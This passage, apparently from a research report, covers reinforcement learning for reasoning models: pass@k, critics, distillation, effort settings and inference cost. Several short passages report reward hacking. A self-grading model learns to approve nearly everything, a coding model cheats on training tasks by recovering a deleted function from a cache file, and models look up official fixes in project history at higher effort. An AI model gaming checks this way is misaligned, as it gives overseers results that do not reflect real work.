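| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

The most common result was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. BoxNet was the main exception, even though the training contained no such puzzles. Gemma gave fewer correct answers overall on BoxNet but solved more of the puzzles at least once. On GPQA, the sixth benchmark, Qwen's pass@1024 fell from 100% to 97.5%, which means little because a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

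The small changes on the AIME aren't reliable either. Each year's exam has 30 questions, and Qwen's opposite results for 2024 and 2025 each depend on two of them. On the 2024 exam, the trained model failed two questions that the base model had solved, but the base model had solved the first in three of its 1,024 attempts and the second in just one.

Results on individual problems are more convincing. The Gemma base model failed one BoxNet puzzle in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved it 749 times. Training also led to large losses. The Qwen base model solved one programming problem 375 times by sorting the numbers first, but after training on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 of its programs for that problem were too slow.

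The same data allow a rough estimate of how much compute elicitation takes. On MATH-500, both AIME exams and BoxNet, one attempt by the trained Qwen model was about as good as four by the base model. Training took 200 steps with 8,192 attempts each, or about 1.6 million attempts. Writing an attempt and learning from it takes about four times as much compute as writing it alone, so training used about as much compute as writing 6.6 million answers. Saving three attempts per question would offset that after roughly 2 million questions, or later if the trained model writes longer answers. This assumes that somebody can recognize the correct one of four answers without extra work, and where nobody can, sampling doesn't replace training.

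### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues split problem-solving into two stages. The model first picks a strategy z for problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Training on one problem makes the strategies that work there more likely, both on that problem and on others that the model represents similarly. As training continues indefinitely, the model keeps only the strategies that the training problems favored most, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

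In an invented example, a base model tries exhaustive search on a planning puzzle 99% of the time, a formula 0.99% and working backward 0.01%. Only working backward solves the puzzle, and the model always carries it out correctly. In 1,024 attempts, the base model has about a 10% chance of solving it. If training rewards formulas and working backward equally on its problems, the model drops exhaustive search and uses the other two methods in the same proportion as before. Working backward had 0.01 of their combined 1 percentage point, so its probability rises to 1%. The trained model is almost certain to solve the puzzle within 1,024 attempts.

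This would look like a discovery, but training would only have made an existing strategy a hundred times as likely. Similarly, in the chess experiments, training moved some correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three. If the training problems had favored search and formulas instead, the model would have lost its only working strategy. The same mechanism can explain both the gains on BoxNet and the lost programming problem.

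Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting can produce such changes, but they don't rule out other processes in real models. They assume a fixed list of strategies, so their model cannot represent the invention of a new one.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) observed this kind of selection directly in *Select and Improve*. They taught some copies of a small Qwen model to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic by working forward, others by working backward, and others by using either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the copies taught both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and scored at least 95%. Those taught only one method leveled off at about 50% or 60%. The models got better at carrying out the methods they had been taught, but the team saw no new methods emerge.

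### What sixteen samples can miss

Cheng and colleagues also looked for changes of strategy in real answers. They took 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both the Qwen base model and the version trained on mathematics. Another language model then grouped the answers by "reasoning route", meaning the main idea used to solve the problem. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

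A route can easily be missing from 16 answers by chance. If the base model takes it 5% of the time, the probability that it never appears is 0.95^16, or 44%. At 1%, the probability is 85%.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole 12.7%. If training had changed nothing, any one route would make at most about 2% of answers look new, so reaching 12.7% would take about six rare routes per question. Amplification explains the figure more easily. If training raises a route from 5% of answers to 70%, that route fills most of the trained model's answers but still has a 44% chance of being absent from the base model's. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search, a standard way to look things up in a sorted list, while none of the base model's did. But the base model used binary search in half of its answers to another question, so it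 already knew the technique.

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%. Training therefore raised the success rate at least 250-fold on the BoxNet puzzle that the trained Gemma model solved 749 times, though the starting rate may have been zero.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, checked how many newly solved problems might be due to luck. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed 265 benchmark problems on all 256 attempts at each. After two passes through the training problems, the model solved 70 of these at least once, but only three of them five times or more. If training had changed nothing, five successes would all fall in the later set of attempts by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence for losses in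 this run is stronger than the evidence for gains. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems it could originally solve, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

### Why training narrows the range, and whether it must

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make other problems harder for it to solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to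 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on these benchmarks above the base model's. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, so the team used a method that makes each failed attempt less likely. On MATH-500, a milder version that gives most weight to problems with few successes scored 75.6% on pass@1 and 96.6% on pass@256, compared with 77.5% and 93.0% for GRPO and 64.5% and 96.2% for the base model. The narrowing therefore seems to come partly from how developers choose and weight problems, which they can change with a small loss in pass@1.

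If reinforcement learning only made the base model's likely answers more likely, developers might get the same result without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that resamples parts of an answer to favor text to which the base model already assigns high probability, and reports scores on par with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested the method and found that it added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning, and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The base model's most likely answers are often wrong, and the method does not check whether they are correct.

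### How to test this at frontier scale

A higher pass@k doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but still concludes that training only sharpened abilities the model already had, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes became no clearer.

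Sampling also cannot prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem, because the model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million attempts without a success. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 30 billion tokens for a single problem, about as many as R1-Zero generated in all its reinforcement learning.

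A more practical test is to count how many base-model attempts match one attempt by the trained model, and to see how this number changes with more training. It was about four in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If it stayed near four after a hundred times more reinforcement learning, the extra training would be a compute-heavy way to draw out abilities the base model already had. If it rose into the millions on new problems, sampling from the base model would no longer be a realistic substitute for training, whatever the base model could do in principle. The comparison should also include ways to help the base model that take little compute, such as better prompts, a few worked examples or a forced opening word.

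*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training can therefore make a long task feasible just by making familiar steps more reliable, and sampling whole attempts from the base model would be a very inefficient way to get the same result. To find out whether the base model already had the skills, researchers could also check each step and let the model retry the ones it got wrong. If the base model still couldn't finish a task that the trained model can, training would have taught more than reliability.

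For frontier models, this comparison requires the model from before reinforcement learning, several versions saved during training, and problems written after pretraining ended. Outside researchers can run it only if the developers give them access to those versions.

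## Can a model learn more from each attempt?

A long attempt yields at most one bit of information because developers mark it only right or wrong, but they could train models differently. Some methods make better use of the same mark, for instance by estimating which steps led to it. Others add more informative feedback, such as an error message or a stronger model's judgment. In experiments, several of these methods cut training compute by a factor of four or more. The inefficiency reflects an early stage of scaling to the extent that these savings hold up in large training runs and on long tasks.

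### Critics

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate at each token how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose the critic puts the chance at 25% at the start, 70% after the model finds a useful substitution, and 10% after it makes an arithmetic slip. The attempt then fails. If the group's average reward is 0.25, GRPO gives every token an advantage of −0.25. With a critic, the training program can instead use the changes in the estimate: +0.45 for the substitution, −0.60 for the slip, and −0.10 when the attempt is marked wrong. These changes add up to −0.25, but they reward the useful step and put most of the penalty on the slip.

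DeepSeek trained R1 without a critic, partly because success is hard to predict midway through a long chain of thought, when the model may still correct an early mistake.

Developers have since returned to using critics. With a critic, a developer needs only one attempt per problem and doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on programming tasks. It reached 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO and 23.0% before training. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the method for GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. However, a new critic's estimates are poor, so the team had to train it on a lot of data beforehand. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also reports matching or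 beating group comparison with one attempt per problem, but its comparisons leave out the critic's compute.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) included it. The study, from the data company Scale AI, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the number of attempts used for each update.

| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
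|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | best critic version ahead by 1.9–2.7 points (4 and 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 and 4,096 attempts) |
| Running commands in a computer terminal | critic ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | all within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO and used 18–29% less compute.

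Both a critic and a larger batch make updates less noisy, so a critic adds little once the batch is large. But a larger batch doesn't remove the errors that the critic itself introduces. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction as

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the batch size, ν is the noise in a single attempt, and c is the alignment with an unlimited batch. Perfect alignment is 1. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 attempts, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.45. With 10,000 attempts, the figures are 0.80 and 0.98. The two methods draw level at about 430 attempts.

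For any one task, then, the saving shrinks as the training budget grows, though it lasts to larger budgets on longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO's noise rose from 13 to 533 when attempts grew from 5 actions to 200, roughly in proportion to their length. The batch size at which GRPO overtook a PPO version that relied heavily on its critic rose from 4 to 65,536. If language models behave the same way, attempts that are ten times as long need batches ten times as large for equally reliable updates, and therefore a hundred times as many tokens. But Wei and colleagues measured this noise only in simulated control tasks, and their terminal experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model with a single run per setting.

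A critic can also use information that the model mustn't see. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gave the critic the reference answer. The model doesn't learn to depend on the answer, because the critic only changes how much credit each token gets. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where a critic without the solution would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid. In another experiment, the critic was given the model's other attempts at the same problem and their marks. This critic beat GRPO, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO.

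### Step rewards and tree search

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt on whether it is correct or useful. These scores let the model being trained learn even from a group of eight attempts that all fail. If one failed attempt contains four valid steps and another contains only one, both have an outcome score of 0, but their step scores still differ after the group average is subtracted. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish between agents' attempts that had the same outcome.

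DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps when developing R1 and reported in 2025 that it hadn't worked. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps, and judging whether a step is correct is hard. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labeling doesn't scale. When a trained model judges the steps, the model being trained can also learn to write text that scores well without being right, which is called reward hacking, and retraining the judge takes more compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it surprising that R1 could do without such a judge.

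Tree search explores several continuations at each point and follows the promising ones, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. DeepSeek found that text offers far too many continuations to explore. It limited the number of branches, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needs a model that can judge which continuations are promising, and DeepSeek had trouble training one.

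Later methods mostly keep the final mark and add step scores to it. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method with the formula

reward = λ × average step score + (1 − λ) × final mark.

With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer whose steps score 0.9 on average earns 0.45, so the model can still increase its reward by writing steps that only look good. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of the final check. PRIME, a method covered in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives step rewards from the marks for final answers, so the steps don't need labels. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought tree search back into training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than R1.

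The risk of reward hacking is greatest when the model grades itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turned each instruction into a checklist and rewarded the model for the share of items its response satisfied. This training raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points when a separate language model did the grading. When the model graded its own responses without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

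### Choosing problems and tokens

Choosing better problems helps without requiring a new grader. If a model attempts each problem eight times, replacing problems it solves 1% of the time with ones it solves half the time yields about 13 times as many groups of attempts that GRPO can learn from. The gain is much smaller if the original problems already suited the model reasonably well. Zhu and colleagues steered pass rates toward 50%, which at most about doubled the speed of training.

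Pass rates rise as the model learns, so developers also need a supply of harder problems. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, and that the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the tests pass again. As the model improved, it found ways to cheat, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Selecting better problems saves compute, but developers have to do more work to create tasks and guard against shortcuts.

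Another way to save compute is to train on only some of the tokens in each attempt. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cuts each attempt at a random point and trains only on the part before the cut. Late tokens are kept less often, so the method gives them more weight when they are kept. In a 1,000-token attempt, token 501 is kept half the time and counts double, while token 901 is kept a tenth of the time and counts ten times. On average, the update is the same as with all the tokens, but it is noisier.

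With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method matched GRPO's accuracy with about half the tokens. It cut the time for processing attempts and updating the model by 29%. But generating the attempts can take about 70% of training time, and the method doesn't shorten that part, so it would cut total training time by only about 9%.

### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model scores every token. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only reads the student's attempt and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

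log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 6/60, or about −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess coach who grades each of a player's own moves. A student that only imitates a teacher's finished answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, since the teacher rarely makes them.

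Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models compares the method with reinforcement learning from the same starting point:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler setup and raised a student model's AIME score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that training the student to imitate finished answers would have taken 9 times as much compute for the same gain, or 30 times as much counting the compute the teacher uses to write those answers. Both ratios depend on extrapolating the gains from imitation from 400,000 problems to 2 million.

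Neither comparison includes the compute for training the teacher. In a third experiment, Thinking Machines trained a small model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. Both models had the same size and starting point, so the copy could easily learn the improvement once the first model had found it. Thinking Machines concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies and little to update the model. Distillation can skip that search only because another model has already done it, which is why the teacher's training compute matters.

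A stronger teacher model doesn't always teach a student better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning gave worse guidance than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart, because its scores didn't separate the student's right answers from the wrong ones. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that, in a simple navigation task, a teacher's scores became noisier the further the student strayed from the teacher's usual path. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), students stopped improving early under larger teachers but improved for longer under copies of themselves that had received further reinforcement learning. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that collapsed into producing a narrow set of faulty responses that its teacher happened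 to score highly.

Having the student write the attempts may also matter less than the early results suggested. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the learning rate and the exact formula for comparing student and teacher explained more of the differences in results than who wrote the attempts. Those experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and answers of at most 2,000 tokens, and a student has less room to drift off course in short answers.

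Frontier developers now use distillation mainly to combine skills. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate specialist for each field with reinforcement learning, then distilled the specialists into one model. Nvidia used more than ten specialized teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The specialists are usually the same size as the student. Combining separate specialists avoids the loss of earlier skills that often occurs when a model learns one field after another. Distillation also replaces some reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek-V4, it "entirely replaced" a stage that had trained on mixed tasks, according to the model's report as quoted by the company VESSL AI. Developers still have to train each specialist by trial and error, so distillation spreads and combines abilities with little compute but doesn't by itself produce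 new ones.

### Learning from error messages and hints

A model can act as its own teacher if it gets extra information after an attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) had a model write a program and then showed it the error message. After seeing the message, the model recalculated the probability of each token it had written. Training then moved the model toward these revised probabilities, so that it would avoid the mistake without seeing the message. In one example, the model had to list the numbers up to n and wrongly included n. After reading "Don't include n", it lowered the probability of the few tokens responsible and left the rest nearly unchanged. The extra step takes little compute because the model only rereads its attempt.

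On LiveCodeBench programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts and went on to score 48.8%, against GRPO's 41.2%. Training and scoring apparently used the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back, so the result is stronger evidence of faster learning on those problems than of better programming in general. The method still beat GRPO when the team averaged the token scores into one number per attempt, which suggests that the content of the error messages helped, as well as scoring each token separately.

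The method also works before the model's first success, when GRPO provides no learning signal, because error messages are already useful at that point. On very hard problems, which the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, the method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

Other teams use more deliberate feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, had a separate, fixed model criticize each attempt step by step. This method beat GRPO by 16.11 points and self-distillation with a reference solution by 5.27 points. The critique mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. Some of the gain may depend on the separate model's competence. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after a critique, then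 trains it to write the better version on the first attempt.

Cursor used hints when training Composer 2.5. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward, so the training program inserts a list of the available tools at that point and trains the model toward what it would have done with the list. Ordinary rewards still cover the whole attempt. Cursor hasn't published how much compute the hints save.

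Self-distillation can also damage reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using full solutions as the extra information. The model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the model could see a solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer and used 9 words of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with about 13,000 tokens and 183 such words when it could not. Training taught it to write just as confidently without a solution, so it was less likely to notice its mistakes.

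Giving the teacher less information reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues suggest that short, confident reasoning works badly on varied or unfamiliar problems but well on a narrow range of tasks, such as the chemistry questions on which Hübotter and colleagues had reported large gains. A critic given the answer avoids this problem because it doesn't give the model text to imitate, but it can't use error messages from the attempt it is judging without biasing the update.

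### Whether the savings last

Critics, problem selection and self-distillation don't need a stronger model, so they could help developers surpass the best existing models. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the trained model became more accurate than its self-teacher had been at the start, even though the self-teacher could read the feedback. Distillation from a stronger model mainly helps developers who are catching up, or who want to transfer an ability they have already spent compute to find.

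There is still little evidence on how these methods perform at scale. Most of these experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer and lasted from under a hundred to about a thousand steps. They measured the compute needed to reach a particular score, which doesn't show whether a method improves the scaling slope or only shifts the curve. The savings also overlap, because critics, larger batches and better problems all make updates less noisy. A fourfold saving from one and a twofold saving from another won't necessarily combine into an eightfold saving.

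Self-distillation may become more useful as models improve. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model and large for the 8-billion-parameter one, while an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. This is probably because the method depends on how well the model can interpret the feedback, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests.

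Long tasks offer the most room for lasting savings in compute. A long software project produces thousands of error messages and test results in addition to a single final grade, and a model that learns from these can get more information from longer attempts. Where the work gives little feedback along the way, as in a search for a proof when nothing shows that an approach is failing, the model still has to learn mostly from whether it succeeded in the end.

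## What do long reasoning and broad search buy when the model is used?

A model that rarely solves a problem can still solve it almost reliably if it makes enough attempts and someone can recognize the right one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

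| Pass rate of one attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

A tenfold drop in the pass rate requires ten times as many attempts, so a small rise in the pass rate can save many attempts. A rise from 1% to 2% would barely show on a benchmark chart, but it cuts the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 230 to 114. Training that raises the pass rate from 0.01% to 1% cuts that number from 23,000 to 230.

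A compute budget can be split between longer reasoning and more attempts. Doubling the length of each attempt reduces the average compute needed per solution if it more than doubles the pass rate, which is quite possible on hard problems. If using ten times as many tokens per attempt raises the pass rate from 0.01% to 1%, the search needs a hundredth of the attempts and a tenth of the compute. At a pass rate of 60%, a solution takes only 1.7 attempts on average, so longer reasoning can save little.

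The formula also explains why repeated sampling often produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Suppose a benchmark has five equal groups of problems, with pass rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. A model solves about 15% of the benchmark with 10 attempts per problem, 35% with 100, 55% with 1,000 and 75% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve most of one more group, although the model hasn't improved.

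### Recognizing the right answer

All this assumes that a correct answer is easy to recognize. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds 1% of the time. If a program can check the answers for almost nothing, a solution costs about $50 on average. If an expert charging $100 an hour has to spend an hour on each answer, a solution costs about $10,050, nearly all of it for checking.

The checker also has to be very reliable. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but also 1% of the wrong ones. If the model's pass rate is 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the pass rate is 0.01%, about 99% of them are wrong, and more attempts mostly add false solutions. The checker's error rate has to be well below the model's pass rate, which is difficult to achieve on the hard problems where search would help most.

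Taking the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, requires no checker, but it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Broad search is therefore most useful in formal mathematics and in programming with good tests, where answers can be checked automatically.

### More tokens for the same answer

Long reasoning has no such requirement, and Ord attributed most of an early reasoning model's gains to it. But models often write far more than a problem needs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight commercial models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills with the listed prices. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many thinking tokens as another.

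The gap was even larger on one AIME problem about a lottery. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved it with much the same argument, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's tokens were much cheaper, yet its answer cost 2.5 times as much. Across all the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than GPT-5.2, even though its listed price was 78% lower.

In 21.8% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more to run. Chen and colleagues raised this figure to 32% in a May 2026 revision, which added agent tasks. Thinking tokens were the main cause, since leaving them out of the bill removed 70% of the reversals in the first version. When the team repeated a query on the same model, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7, so the length of a chain of thought depends on chance as well as the problem's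 difficulty.

These figures show cost per query, not cost per correct answer, so some of the extra tokens may have improved accuracy. Cheap models are also usually small and use less compute per token. Still, if one model uses 461 tokens for a solution and another uses 11,749, most of the longer chain can't be necessary to solve the problem.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models need fewer steps. They used five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models had to add lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, tell whether a string contained an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. Each task came in lengths from 2 to 500 items.

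The typical problem size a model could handle rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, growing about 1.6 times with each doubling of parameters. But correct answers from the larger models weren't systematically shorter. The largest model had 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it used about 47 times as much compute for an answer of the same length.

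The result may not apply to other models. All five learned to reason by imitating R1, so they may have copied the length of its reasoning. *When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite for Olmo-3, a family of open models. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the version with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 7 billion and used fewer tokens.

### What a higher effort setting buys

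Comparisons between models mix differences in size, training and price. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead varies only the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks. It tests eight models on competition mathematics, science questions, tasks in a computer terminal and software engineering.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight and gained five when it went from "high" to "xhigh", so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. All eight models lost at least one terminal task between their lowest and highest settings.

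These losses are weaker evidence of harm than they appear, because each model tried each terminal task only once per setting. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at one setting and an 82% chance at the next. On average, it will solve about 14 tasks at the lower setting but fail them at the higher one, even though the higher setting is slightly better for every task. In a separate test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce.

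*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, provides firmer evidence that higher effort can do harm. Higher effort raised Sol's score on 200 questions from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Chance alone would seldom cause that drop, from 31 correct answers to 16. The Gemini model may have looked at more details of the images but misread them, then reasoned from those errors.

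The extra cost is clearer than the losses. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where higher effort couldn't have improved the result. On these software engineering tasks, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Only part of the increase came from longer thinking, because the model also took 28.4 steps instead of 14.7 and reread the growing record of its work at each step. In the most extreme case across all models, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

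Turning reasoning off can also be expensive, because a little reasoning before each step can save many steps. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, took an average of 21.5 steps and cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort, where it averaged 5.4 steps.

Some of the apparent return to inference compute came from models looking up the answer more often at higher effort. In the original version of the software benchmark, a model could find the official fix in the project's history. Sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

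Users can't tell in advance which tasks need more effort, and the models did not consistently do better than random allocation when they chose their own setting from the task description. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if a checker rejected the answer worked better. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised Sol's success rate on the terminal tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%.

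Some of that gain comes from having two attempts instead of one. The rule also relied on the benchmark's own grader, and few users have an equivalent for their own work. Where a good checker exists, though, users can avoid much of the waste from excessive effort without changing the model.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which covers 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, found that reasoning tokens helped more on problems that require several steps of inference than on factual recall or on tests where models already score near the maximum.

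### Training for shorter reasoning

Ordinary RLVR gives a model little reason to be brief. A correct answer earns 1 whether it took 500 tokens or 50,000, so one more round of checking costs the model nothing and occasionally catches a mistake. The simplest remedy is to make the reward depend on length. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used

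reward = γ^K × correctness + formatting reward,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, correctness is 0 or 1, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer earns 0.90 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.74 after 3,000. A wrong answer earns nothing for correctness, however short it is.

With this reward, GRPO can also learn from a group in which all eight attempts succeed, because the shorter successes get a positive advantage and the longer ones a negative one.

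A small change in γ can reverse which method training favors. Suppose a model can either reason for 3,000 tokens and succeed 90% of the time, or reason for 300 tokens and succeed 60% of the time. With γ = 0.9999, the average rewards are 0.67 and 0.58, so training favors the longer method. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.04 and 0.44, so training favors the shorter one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of strategies, there is always a γ close enough to 1 that the strategy with the highest average reward is the shortest of the most accurate ones.

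In experiments, discounting shortened a Qwen model's answers to GSM8K problems by 22% and a Llama model's by 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. With discounting, Microsoft's Phi-4 used 37% fewer tokens on the 2025 AIME and scored 19.3% instead of 14.0%, though that exam has only 30 questions. On another set of competition problems, its score fell by about one point. In a further test, steeper discounts kept shortening the answers but eventually reduced accuracy. Most of these answers were only a few hundred tokens long, so the savings may differ for models that reason for tens of thousands.

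Newer methods have made larger cuts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that its training method cut the token use of two small Qwen models by factors of 2.9 and 4.2 and slightly raised their accuracy. Two methods that stopped a model's reasoning early, without training, lowered its accuracy by about 25 and 30 points.

Developers of larger models have adopted the same principle. Sun and colleagues note that Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, while Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling with a per-token penalty that depends on the effort setting. Excess length therefore looks like an early-stage inefficiency, because it follows from a reward that ignored length, and developers can change the reward. However, a threefold cut in tokens would shift the curve of performance against inference compute without by itself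 making the curve steeper.

### What search has achieved in mathematics

Mathematical research is a good test of what inference compute can achieve, because the problems are hard and a computer can check many of the solutions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an unreleased model's results on ten long-standing problems. The results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost an average of about $200 per problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

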